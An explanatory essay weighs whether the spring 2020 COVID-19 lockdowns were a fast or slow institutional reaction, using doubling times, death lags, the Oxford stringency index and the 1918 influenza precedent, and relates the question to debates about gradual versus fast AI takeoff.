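# Whether the spring 2020 lockdowns count as a slow or a fast institutional reaction

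## The dispute and the terms it needs

COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, first appeared as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Within about ten weeks of the first reports, governments outside China began to close schools and shops and order whole populations to stay at home, restrictions with no peacetime precedent. People still dispute whether that reaction was fast or slow, though both sides mostly agree on the dates.

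*The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* (Dye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) contains evidence that the reaction was fast and evidence that it was slow. It compared 30 European countries and found that most of them locked down within a short period in March. An index of containment and health measures, which runs from 0 to 100, passed 70 on average by 16 March. Governments with different parties in power and different health services took similar drastic measures at almost the same time. But the average country locked down nine days after its first death, and in nine days a typical epidemic grew more than tenfold. Health officials can trace the contacts of a few dozen patients but not of tens of thousands, so the countries that waited were left with less targeted measures.

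Two large inquiries judged the response too slow. An international panel co-chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, called February 2020 "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late".

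AI safety researchers took up the question while the first wave was still recent. They had no AI catastrophe to study, but the pandemic was a threat that experts had predicted for years and that grew visibly. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that most institutions had failed to use the lessons of earlier epidemics and the warning from China. She concluded that, unless institutions improve, a gradual arrival of advanced AI might not be much safer than a sudden one. Rohin Shah, who wrote the AI safety research digest Alignment Newsletter, replied that a two-month response was too slow for COVID-19 but would be more than fast enough for an AI transition that lasts years.

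### Why small numbers were misleading

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal stretches of time. Such growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. If an epidemic starts with N cases and doubles every T days, after t days it has N × 2^(t/T) cases.

By 12 March 2020, the United Kingdom had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people around that time could not really grasp how quickly doubling would turn such figures into very large ones. If cases double every three days, 590 become 4,720 in nine days and about 604,000 in thirty. If they double every six days, 590 become about 19,000 in thirty days, so mistaking one doubling time for the other changes the month's result by a factor of 32. Real epidemics don't follow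 this formula for long, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of new people to infect.

Scientists at first overestimated the doubling time of COVID-19. The early literature, which drew mostly on China, put it at five to seven days. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the early growth of confirmed cases in European countries, before strong restrictions took hold, and got an average of about three days, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3. Confirmed cases can rise because a country tests more, but Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which more testing would not increase, also doubled every two to three days. Dye and colleagues used deaths in 24 countries and estimated 2.5 days. Because the three kinds of data roughly agree, the shorter doubling time looks solid.

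*Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* defines the reproduction number, R, as the average number of onward infections from each infected person. R0 is its value at the outset, when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. The epidemic grows exponentially when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. To stop the growth, a country has to prevent a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R, which is half if R is 2 and three quarters if R is 4. According to *The reproduction number of COVID-19 and its correlation with public health interventions*, R across the European Union began at about 4.2, with a wide margin of error, and had fallen to about 0.67 by 10 May 2020.

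R is a poor guide to how fast a government must move, however, because it contains no unit of time. If each patient infects two others, the epidemic grows much faster when those infections happen within three days than when they take two weeks. Pellis and colleagues showed that an observed growth rate of 0.25 per day fits values of R0 anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on how soon infected people are assumed to pass the virus on. They argued that the doubling time and the delay before infections become visible are better guides to when a government should act. That seems right for a dispute about reaction speed, and the doubling time is the natural unit of time to use.

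Growth and decline also happen at different speeds. Simple trend lines in *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak* show that London's daily hospital admissions doubled every 3.4 days before the lockdown and halved every 11.5 days during it. At those rates, undoing one extra week of growth takes more than three weeks of lockdown.

### The lag between infection and death

Deaths from COVID-19 typically occur weeks after infection. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* allows an average of 24 days, 6 from infection to symptoms and 18 from symptoms to death. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* assumes about 22 days from infection to death and about 11 from infection to a confirmed test. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates only 18 days from infection to death.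 Its estimate is lower because quick deaths are overrepresented while an epidemic is growing, when most infections are recent and the slower deaths from them have not happened yet.

If cases double every three days, the 18 to 24 days between infection and death allow six to eight doublings. If growth continues unchecked, the number of new infections per day when a patient dies is therefore 64 to 256 times what it was on the day that patient caught the virus. A minister who waits for deaths to mount before acting is responding to infections from about three weeks earlier. Case counts are more current but incomplete. In the United Kingdom, it was clear by 13 March that true cases were several times higher than earlier estimates, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

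The lag also does harm after a government has acted. From 13 March the British authorities recommended that people with symptoms isolate themselves. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept doubling at the same pace for about nine more days, rising roughly eightfold, before growth slowed. Italy showed a similar delay after it closed its schools nationwide. So if a government waits to see whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one, cases double about three times in the meantime. Early in an outbreak that increase may be bearable, since the total can still be small, but by mid-March it was very harmful in most of western Europe.

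### Advice and lockdown

Advisory measures are official requests to isolate, keep a distance or work from home, with no legal force. A lockdown is a legally binding order for most people to stay at home or for most of public life to close. In everyday speech in 2020, people often didn't distinguish the two, which has caused a good deal of confusion about dates. The British government advised household quarantine and social distancing on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown from 23 March. Either date can count as the day it reacted, and in the week between them the epidemic had time to double more than twice.

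Many people also stay at home because they are frightened or because their employer has told them to, so infections can fall before any legal order takes effect. That is why *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* treats voluntary changes and government rules as separate influences on the death toll in the 13 countries it covers. Anyone judging how fast institutions reacted has to decide whether to count what people did out of fear as part of the institutional reaction.

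The lockdown date can also mislead as a measure of speed. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She added that there would at least have been time to find out what the milder restrictions achieved. If she is right, a government that reacts quickly enough might never lock down, and a ranking by lockdown date would omit it or place it last.

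### Gradual and fast takeoff

In AI, "takeoff" means the transition from systems with limited effects to systems that transform the world. The idea involves a feedback loop, which *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates with programming tools. A model that helps engineers write code might do 1 per cent of the work of building its successor. Later models might do 5 per cent, then 50, and a system that can do everything humans do could by definition do all of it. Each model shortens the time needed to build the next. People who accept this loop still disagree about how long the transition takes.

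The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, classified AI takeoffs by how long they take. In the summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, preferred to define a slow takeoff by its economic effects, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Any year of doubling falls inside some four-year interval, so the definition separates slow takeoffs from fast ones only if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. In a slow takeoff, annual growth would pass through about 19 per cent on its way to 100 per cent. At today's rate of roughly 3 per cent, output takes more than twenty years to double.

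"Slow" is therefore a misleading word for what Christiano meant. A change that takes a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns readers of its textbook that this kind of takeoff is "by no means" slow. A better term is "gradual takeoff", a rise to transformative power over years in which weaker systems change the world first. A fast takeoff is too sudden for weaker systems to do so.

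Christiano's yardstick can hide gradual progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it remains a small part of the economy, and then come to dominate the economy quite suddenly. Engineers would have seen this coming, but the output figures would show a jump. A finance ministry that watches only output would therefore get far less warning than a laboratory that tests each new model.

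People who expect a gradual takeoff often find it reassuring because it leaves time to work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend. How reassuring it is depends partly on how hard alignment is. Optimists think engineers will find and fix faults in weak systems before strong ones arrive. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety rules. Developers can patch the model in its next version, and in a gradual takeoff they could keep doing so. Pessimists think these fixes will stop working once systems become much more capable, and that the only safe course is to delay building such systems.

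Both plans depend on institutions. Patching works only if companies, including competitors, look for the faults and accept the cost of fixing them, while delay requires governments that can impose it and get other governments to agree. If nobody uses the extra years, a gradual takeoff is not much safer than a fast one. So people who think alignment is easy and people who think it is very hard both have a reason to care how quickly institutions moved in 2020.

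### What goes into a verdict

A reaction time can be measured only after specifying which warning starts it and which action ends it. Italy's national lockdown came about ten weeks after the first reports from Wuhan. European countries locked down an average of nine days after their first death. Both figures are sound, so a writer can make governments look slow or quick by choosing between them. The choice of end date also affects the result. Britain issued advice a week before it locked down, and either date could count as its reaction.

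Whether a lockdown counts as slow or fast also depends on the unit of measurement. Italy locked down on 9 March with 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths, according to Pellis and colleagues, and India on 24 March with 434 cases and no deaths. Italy acted fifteen days earlier by date, but India acted far earlier relative to the size of its known epidemic, though neither country was finding all its cases. Counting in doublings of the epidemic instead of days would bring the two measures closer together, because it accounts for how fast the epidemic was growing.

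The last term is the benchmark. One can compare how governments reacted in 2020 with how governments reacted in earlier crises, with what forecasters expected, with how the most successful countries reacted, or with how fast the threat itself grew. Much of the disagreement between Krakovna and Shah is about which benchmark to use. Sixty days is a small part of a takeoff that lasts several years, but a virus that doubles every three days will double twenty times in sixty days.

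## Which dates to count from and to

The two-month figure that Krakovna and Shah argued about is rounded. Britain's reaction took 3 to 83 days, depending on which dates you count from and to.

### From the first reports to half the world at home

Most chronologies start on 31 December 2019, when the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) found a statement about cases of "viral pneumonia" on the website of the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission. The WHO (2020) gave this account in its June timeline, but in the April version it wrote that the Wuhan authorities had reported the cluster (WHO, 2020). The correction matters for judging China's openness, but the date is the same in both versions.

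People in Wuhan had earlier signals. Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, dates the first known case to 8 December and says that on 26 December the commission heard of a family cluster of three cases. On 30 December the commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about treating such patients, according to Xinhua's *Timeline of China releasing information on COVID-19 and advancing international cooperation int'l* (2020). Foreign governments had little chance to act on any of this, so the earliest fair start date is 31 December for them and some days earlier for the Chinese authorities.

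The most important question in January was whether the virus passed between people, and the world did not get the answer on a single day. On 14 January WHO officials told a press briefing that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", while the organisation tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. The same day, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*, Chinese health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. China publicly acknowledged person-to-person transmission on 20 January, which the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) treats as the turning point in the Chinese response. Two days later a WHO mission to Wuhan said that the evidence suggested such transmission but that more investigation was needed.

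China locked down Wuhan, a city of about eleven million people, on 23 January. The WHO's emergency committee met that day and split evenly on whether the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", the organisation's formal alarm. The rules allowed no intermediate level of warning, and several members thought they had too little information to vote yes. On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak qualified, and the WHO declared the emergency. At that point there were 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. On 4 February, with 176 cases outside China, the WHO's director-general told governments that they had "a window of opportunity".

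Around 21 February Italian health officials discovered that the virus was already spreading locally in the northern region of Lombardy. On 24 February the leaders of a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially", to do what China had done. Italy locked down nationwide on 9 March. Two days later the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The word "pandemic" was only a description, because the WHO had formally declared an international emergency, and issued recommendations to every country, almost six weeks earlier.

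Stay-at-home measures then spread very quickly. *Coronavirus* (2020), a count by the French news agency AFP, puts the number of people covered at 500 million by 18 March, a billion on 23 March and three billion on 25 March. India's lockdown accounts for much of the last jump. On 2 April the total passed half of humanity, at 3.9 billion people in more than 90 countries and territories, including people whose governments had only advised them to stay in. Eastern Eye's *Half of humanity in virus confinement*, which carried AFP's tally, gives a figure of 2.78 billion people under compulsory confinement in 49 countries and territories. Four days earlier, the figure in Philstar's *4 in 10 people worldwide confined in some form* (2020) was 2.45 billion. So about 36 per cent of the world's population was under lockdown in the strict sense, a measure that hardly any country had used a month before.

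### The British count

British officials noticed the first reports almost at once. BBC News reported that on 3 January Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded a bulletin about 27 pneumonia patients in Wuhan from ProMED, an alert service for emerging diseases. NERVTAG, the committee that advises the British government on new respiratory viruses, discussed the outbreak by telephone on 13 January, according to its minutes (NERVTAG, 2020). Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, dates the first meeting of SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group for emergencies, to 22 January. Laboratories confirmed the first two British cases on 31 January, and officials announced the first death on 5 March, according to a parliamentary committee quoted by Lowry (2021).

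According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, first chaired a meeting of the government's crisis committee on 2 March. That day, the government's modelling committee produced an assessment implying more than 500,000 deaths. On 10 March Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, emailed a Downing Street adviser a paper on when to trigger restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that he was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it.

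By 13 March it was clear that the existing approach of slowing the virus risked overwhelming the health service. The advisory measures followed on 16 March and the lockdown on 23 March.

| Start of the count | Days to the advisory measures of 16 March | Days to the lockdown of 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December: first reports from Wuhan | 76 | 83 |
| 22 January: WHO mission finds signs of human-to-human transmission | 54 | 61 |
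| 30 January: WHO declares an emergency | 46 | 53 |
| 2 March: British modellers' assessment | 14 | 21 |
| 11 March: WHO uses the word "pandemic" | 5 | 12 |
| 13 March: existing approach clearly failing | 3 | 10 |

The largest number in the table is nearly 28 times the smallest. In the bottom rows, three days is about one doubling of the epidemic and ten days is a little over three. Converting days into doublings would help with those rows but not with the top row, because Britain had no known epidemic on 31 December.

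### What each start date tests

Counting from the first signal shows whether anyone in government noticed the threat. Britain did well by that measure, since Van-Tam was tracking the outbreak within three days. But 31 December is a harsh starting date for judging anything beyond detection. The signal then was a few dozen patients, most of them stallholders at one market. Few of the alerts that ProMED circulates lead to a pandemic, so a government that closed schools after each one would react quickly but would nearly always close them needlessly.

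Noticing an outbreak in Wuhan was also much easier than noticing one at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that decision makers did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected in Britain, because testing capacity was limited and surveillance inadequate. According to BBC News, the inquiry concluded that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the government's scientists recommended no new course because they did not know how many people already had the virus. The problem with counting from 13 March is that the failure became clear on that date partly because Britain had tested so little. Better testing would have raised the alarm sooner, and the reaction time counted from that alarm might well have been longer. The ten days to lockdown are evidence of how ministers decide once they are convinced, but they exclude the weeks it took to convince them.

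A test of belief, meaning whether leaders accept what their advisers tell them, naturally starts from expert consensus, but that consensus is hard to date. In her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett places the warning signs at the point when scientists knew that China had substantially more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond China. Since she criticises the governments for wasting February, she must mean a date no later than early that month. Yet scientists can agree that a threat is serious well before they agree on what to do about it. The BBC's account mentions caution about lockdown among SAGE's experts, and Hallett says that the governments had received "clear and compelling advice" by mid-March. A critic who counts from early February to the lockdown is therefore partly blaming ministers for ignoring advice they had not yet received.

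The start of March is a better example of disbelief. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a republished Reuters investigation, reports that on 3 March, one day after the modellers' assessment, Johnson told a press conference that the country was "extremely well prepared" and joked that he was still shaking hands with everyone. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, stood beside him and passed on the committee's prediction that as many as 80 per cent of people might catch the virus. The prime minister had this information by then, so a failure to detect the virus in China or a failure by the WHO to communicate can't explain the 14 days before the first serious measures.

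Official recognition has an exact date that is the same for every country, which makes it convenient for comparisons. But a late declaration makes every country look quick, and governments may wait for it before acting. According to the BBC, Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment and thought it best to wait until the WHO had accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry's report calls this "the wrong approach". Britain locked down 12 days after the WHO's declaration on 11 March, which seems fast, but waiting for the WHO was part of the reason it locked down late.

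Counting from the start of local spread allows for the virus reaching countries at different times. The first confirmed case is a poor marker of local spread, since it may be a single traveller and depends on who gets tested. The first death is harder to miss, but it reflects an infection from about three weeks earlier. Britain locked down 18 days after its first death, twice the European average of nine that Dye and colleagues found. This is stronger evidence that Britain was slow than the 83 days it took from 31 December, because every other country's count from that date is long too.

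### What counts as a reaction

Governments usually start with measures that are easy to adopt. Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, examined the order in which governments adopted their policies and found that a country was more likely than not to have information campaigns, international travel controls and a testing policy within 20 days of its first measure of any kind. Economic support tended to come later. A count that ends with the first measure will therefore make most governments look prompt, including those that went on to do badly.

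Ending the count with official advice makes sense if people follow it, and advice is politically easier for a government to give. Ending it with the legal order tests whether ministers were willing to compel people, which was a much larger decision. Some of the British delay came from having to invent the policy. Hallett found that none of the four governments had anticipated or planned for a lockdown, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the order of 23 March as "hitherto unimaginable". Once ministers had decided, they moved quickly by using existing public health law, which Hallett says enabled rapid action but reduced parliamentary scrutiny and caused a good deal of public confusion. The regulations that made the order binding in England took effect only on 26 March, so the count could just as well be 86 days as 83.

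If the purpose was to stop the epidemic, the count should end on the day when R fell below 1. That end date reflects how well the order was carried out as well as when it was made, since an order that nobody obeys leaves R unchanged. Nobody could observe that day as it happened, so researchers have to estimate it afterwards from hospital admissions and deaths, and their estimate depends on the lag they assume. Counting to that day also credits the government with the caution of people who stayed at home unasked. If that caution and the advice of 16 March had already brought R below 1 before 23 March, this count would end before the lockdown began.

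The strength of the warning that starts a count should match the scale of the action that ends it. It is reasonable to ask how long a government took to get from a faint signal to a minor precaution, or from a clear warning to a drastic decision. The figure of 83 days runs from the faintest signal to the most drastic action, and the figure of 3 days runs from the latest plausible warning to something short of a lockdown, so neither is much help in judging the quality of British institutions. The period from 2 March to 23 March seems the most informative to me, because it begins when the prime minister had a clear forecast and ends with a decision proportionate to it.

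### The Oxford tracker

Hale and colleagues built the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, with the help of about 400 volunteers, to compare countries on a common scale. For each day from 1 January 2020, they recorded the policies of more than 180 countries in 19 areas, from school closures to income support. They counted a policy from the day it took effect, not the day the government announced it.

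The tracker's best-known product is the stringency index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of nine scores. Eight of them cover restrictions: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, internal movement and international travel. The ninth covers public information campaigns. When a policy is in place, its score is

I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

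where v is the level that the volunteers recorded and N is the highest level on that scale. F is 1 if the scale distinguishes national from local policies, and 0 if it does not. For scales that do, f is 1 for a policy that covers the whole country and 0 for one that covers only part of it. A local policy therefore loses half a level. Where there is no policy, the score is 0.

On the stay-at-home scale, level 1 is a recommendation, level 2 is an order with exceptions for things like buying food, and level 3, the highest, is an order with almost no exceptions. National advice to stay at home scores 33.3, less than an order covering a few towns, which scores 50. A national lockdown of the British kind scores 66.7. Because the index averages nine scores, moving from national advice to a national order adds only 3.7 points to it, while a full national information campaign adds 11.1.

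Governments tended to close several things at once, so the index rose steeply in March. Hale and colleagues also compared it with a statistical model that estimates overall strictness from all the indicators, and the two correlated at 0.98, so equal weighting does little to distort the broad picture. But they warn against reading much into single-digit changes, and the legal step that turns advice into a lockdown is, by itself, a single-digit change. The stay-at-home scale is therefore a better measure than the index for dating a lockdown.

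The index also doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. Britain and France got the same stay-at-home level in spring 2020, although France required residents to fill in a form before leaving the house and Britain did not. The stringency index also leaves out testing and contact tracing (a broader index of containment and health measures includes them), so a country that kept its outbreak small by finding cases can look lax. Where national and local rules differed, the volunteers recorded the stricter one, which inflates the scores of large countries with uneven rules.

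Hale and colleagues compared their data with CoronaNet, another database of pandemic policies. The two indices had an average correlation of 0.85 over time within a single country, but only 0.275 across countries. The researchers attribute the gap to CoronaNet's method, which scores each government relative to others at the time. Whatever the cause, the trackers are more reliable for dating when a country tightened its rules than for identifying which country was strictest.

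In the tracker's data, nearly all of the 183 countries in one comparison reached 50 on the containment and health index within about the same fortnight in mid-March, although the virus had reached them at very different times. Most did so before their tenth death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues suggest that governments may have watched their neighbours, or the world as a whole, and acted together. If they are right, local spread did not prompt the response in much of the world. A country that shut down on 23 March with nine cases looks almost instantaneous when judged by its own epidemic, and took 83 days counting from 31 December, but it may have been reacting to Italy's lockdown two weeks earlier.

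## The case that the reaction was fast

People who call the reaction fast usually compare it with precedent or with forecasts. Earlier pandemics had led to shorter and narrower closures, mostly in single cities, and in early March 2020 many well-informed people thought full lockdowns were not feasible in Europe. Both comparisons are mostly accurate, but they are better evidence of how strict the reaction was than of how early it came.

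### American cities in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 40 million people, and the closures it prompted are the nearest precedent for those of 2020. Those earlier closures were largely in the United States. *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson, 2007) reports that the United States, unlike Europe, put considerable effort into public health measures during the pandemic.

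Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, used newspapers and health department records to reconstruct what 43 large cities did. They tracked three types of compulsory measures: closing schools, banning public gatherings, and isolating the sick or quarantining their contacts. Every city used at least one, and the most common combination, used in 34 cities, was closing schools and banning gatherings together, for a median of four weeks. Gathering bans typically shut saloons and places of entertainment, but parades to sell war bonds sometimes went ahead, and the researchers found no city that stopped people from shopping for food or medicine. None of the three measures ordered the general population to stay at home.

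Governments went much further in 2020 than in 1918. The 43 cities had about 23 million people, or 22 per cent of Americans, and about 120 times as many people were under compulsory confinement on 2 April 2020. According to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), few American cities kept their measures for more than six weeks. Italy's national lockdown ran for eight weeks before its first major easing.

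The comparison of speed is less clear. From the dates Markel and colleagues list, the median city took 18 days from its first case to its first measure, with a range of 6 to 46. Britain took 52 days from its first confirmed cases to its lockdown. That gap may exaggerate how slow Britain was, because British laboratories were already picking up isolated patients in January 2020, while doctors in 1918 had no test for the virus and a city's first recorded case could come well after the disease had arrived.

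St Louis and Philadelphia, the usual examples of a quick and a slow response in 1918, show how much the choice of start date matters. *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) counts from the first reported civilian cases. By that count, St Louis acted after two days and Philadelphia took about 14 days longer, enough time for an influenza epidemic to double three to five times. Markel and colleagues counted from the day when weekly deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed twice their normal level.

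| Start of the count | Days to first measure, St Louis | Days to first measure, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| First known case (Markel and colleagues) | 15 | 37 |
| First reported civilian cases (Hatchett and colleagues) | 2 | about 16 |
| Deaths at twice their normal level (Markel and colleagues) | 1 | 8 |

By the last of these counts Philadelphia was only a day slower than the median city.

Deaths are probably the fairest starting point, since people could count them in both pandemics. Only four of the 43 cities acted before their death rate had doubled. Two of them were New York and Chicago, and the historian John Barry (2007) questioned the accuracy of the historical record there in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, so the real number may be smaller. In 2020, by contrast, most countries had strict measures in place before their tenth death.

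Even Italy, which acted late by the standards of 2020, compares well with Philadelphia. When Philadelphia acted, influenza and pneumonia were killing about 37 more people than usual per 100,000 residents each week. By 8 March, the day before Italy locked down, its official COVID-19 death toll was 366 in total, or about 0.6 per 100,000. The gap is about sixtyfold, but much of it arises because COVID-19 takes longer to kill. The time from infection to death is 18 to 24 days for COVID-19, compared with the ten days that Markel and colleagues assumed for influenza. If COVID-19 cases double every three days, they grow by a factor of about 6 to 25 in the extra 8 to 14 days. This delay explains most of Italy's apparent lead, though probably not all of it.

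Before 2020 experts were also unsure that such measures worked. In December 2006 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that they might help in a pandemic but should not be oversold. Studies of the 1918 pandemic then found that cities that acted early had lower peaks in deaths, about half as high in Hatchett's sample. Total deaths fell much less, by 10 to 30 per cent in the most successful cities, because many residents could still catch the virus when the restrictions ended. Lipsitch told CIDRAP News that the main benefit of delay was to buy time for a vaccine. The governments that locked down in March 2020 had no vaccine and no firm date for one, so they went much further than the evidence from 1918 clearly supported.

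SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, is a more recent precedent for how quickly the alarm was raised, but not for how quickly governments locked down. The first known cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese authorities took nearly three months to officially report the outbreak to the WHO, in February 2003. In 2019 about three weeks passed between the first known case and the public notice from Wuhan. Health officials stopped SARS after roughly 8,000 known cases by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, so governments never had to consider closing whole countries. Few rich countries learned much from it directly. Among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only Canada had more than 100 cases and the others averaged six, according to Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19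 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*.

### Two weeks in March

Sebhatu and colleagues tried to explain why such different countries had acted at almost the same time. They used the Oxford tracker's daily data on 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020 to study five policies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running public information campaigns. They counted only nationwide policies. Almost 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four policies within two weeks in March.

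That does not mean 80 per cent of them had locked down, because an information campaign does not confine anyone and a country can close its schools while leaving most of public life open. Adoption was still very fast for governments. New policies normally spread slowly from a few early adopters to the rest, and some countries never adopt them.

To find out what drove the timing, the researchers used a Cox model, a standard statistical tool for studying when events happen. The model estimates a hazard, which is roughly the chance that a country without a given policy will adopt it on a given day:

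h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here t is the number of days since the country's first confirmed case, and h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all countries. Each x is something that might speed up or delay adoption, such as deaths per 100,000 people, hospital beds, or how many countries in the same region already have the policy. When x goes up by one, the hazard is multiplied by exp(β), the hazard ratio.

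Each additional neighbour in the same region that had already adopted a policy made a country about a third more likely to adopt it on any given day (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54), and three such neighbours multiplied the chance by 2.3. A country's own deaths were a poor predictor of adoption. Stronger democracies were slightly slower to adopt, by about 6 per cent for each point on a 100-point scale of electoral democracy, though that estimate was only just statistically significant. They also responded more to what their neighbours did.

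Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that governments were copying one another. When nobody knows how well a policy works, a leader who adopts it along with everyone else at least can't be accused of being slow. Neighbouring countries may also have acted together because they faced the same threat at the same time. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting adopters region by region, and their results held up when they also allowed for the WHO's announcement of 11 March. But their model measures time from each country's first case, not by calendar date. Growing alarm everywhere during March, such as over the news from Italian hospitals, could therefore look like the influence of neighbours. Copying probably explains a good part of the pattern, but the hazard ratio may overstate its effect.

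If governments did copy one another, the two-week rush is weaker evidence of quick institutions than it seems. A country can copy its neighbours within days once one of them has acted, but no European country imposed a national lockdown until 9 March. If other governments shared Whitty's reluctance to go first, copying would have delayed Europe's lockdowns in February and then sped up their spread in March.

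### The forecasts that failed

Sammy Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, made the case by comparing forecasts with what happened. The post appeared in June on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. "X-risks" are existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Martin had written in late February that the virus was partly a test run of how people would behave during such a threat. By June he thought that he and many others on the forum had been right to expect governments to be slow and incoherent, but had given too little weight to the possibility that many countries would eventually react very strongly.

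One of Martin's examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who warned on 19 March that people should not hope for much from a government that copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Martin took him to mean that most governments could not suppress the virus without going nearly as far as China, which had forcibly isolated patients. Two months later, countries from Germany to New Zealand had suppressed their first waves with some of China's methods. Hanson's remark was not a precise forecast, though, and Martin says only that Hanson "seemingly" made the claim.

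Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, predicted on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would eventually die. Even the highest estimates of the actual toll are far below that range. But his figures imply that the virus would kill 5 to 20 per cent of the people it infected, which overestimated how deadly the disease was. Early reports suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of infected people of every age would need a hospital bed. An estimate from Imperial College London later put the share at 4.4 per cent. Martin estimated that about 2 per cent of infected people would die if hospitals could not cope. At that rate, just under 80 million people would die if half the world caught the virus, so a large part of Wei Dai's error had nothing to do with how anybody reacted.

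Martin acknowledged this problem but replied that the hospital figures could not explain mistakes about how many people would catch the virus or which measures governments would take. That's a fair reply for the first wave. According to a later comment under the post, antibody surveys suggested that only 6 or 7 per cent of people in Britain had caught the virus by the end of July 2020. Wei Dai's forecast of infections looks better in the longer run. By 2022, after the Omicron variant had spread, the virus had very probably infected more than half of humanity, although many people had been vaccinated by then. The reaction of 2020 postponed many infections, which helped a lot because vaccines arrived in the meantime.

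According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, and this was one reason Britain delayed. Compliance then turned out higher than expected. This example is the closest to government but the hardest to confirm, and the findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry only partly support it. The BBC reported that the government's scientists were cautious about lockdown, but that is much weaker than being almost certain that the public would disobey. Britain also had no plan for a lockdown, which could by itself explain much of the delay. It is safer to treat the claim as Martin's understanding of the advice, as of June 2020, than as an established cause of the delay.

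People outside LessWrong were also surprised by the lockdowns. Martin quotes Tara Kirk Sell, a public health researcher, who said in a podcast that she had had little faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States. He also notes that government modellers had expected London to run out of intensive care beds, which did not happen.

But other forecasters did much better. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Wei Dai became more optimistic after reading a blog post arguing that every modern population would accept draconian measures before letting its health care collapse. An economist quoted in the comments under Martin's post said on 9 March that he expected fairly few deaths in most rich countries, but only because of drastic measures. So the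 reaction beat the expectations of a group already inclined to worry about institutional failure, and Martin was looking for predictions that had gone wrong. He shows that this group made a consistent error, but not that informed people in general did.

### Why R stayed near 1

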